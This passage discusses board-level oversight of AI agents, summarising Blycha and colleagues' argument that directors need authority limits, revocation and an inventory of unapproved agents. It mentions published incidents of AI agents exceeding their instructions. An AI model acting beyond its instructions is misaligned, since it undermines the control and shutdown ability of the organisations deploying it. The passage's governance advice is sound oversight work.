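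Companies that only use AI need simpler oversight. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that AI agents will exceed their instructions, so a responsible director could not approve one without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Because they are promoting a registry for agents, they have an interest in that conclusion, but both precautions make sense without a registry. Blycha and colleagues also believe most organizations contain agents that nobody approved, so a board could begin by asking managers which agents are in use, what each can do without permission, and who can shut it down.
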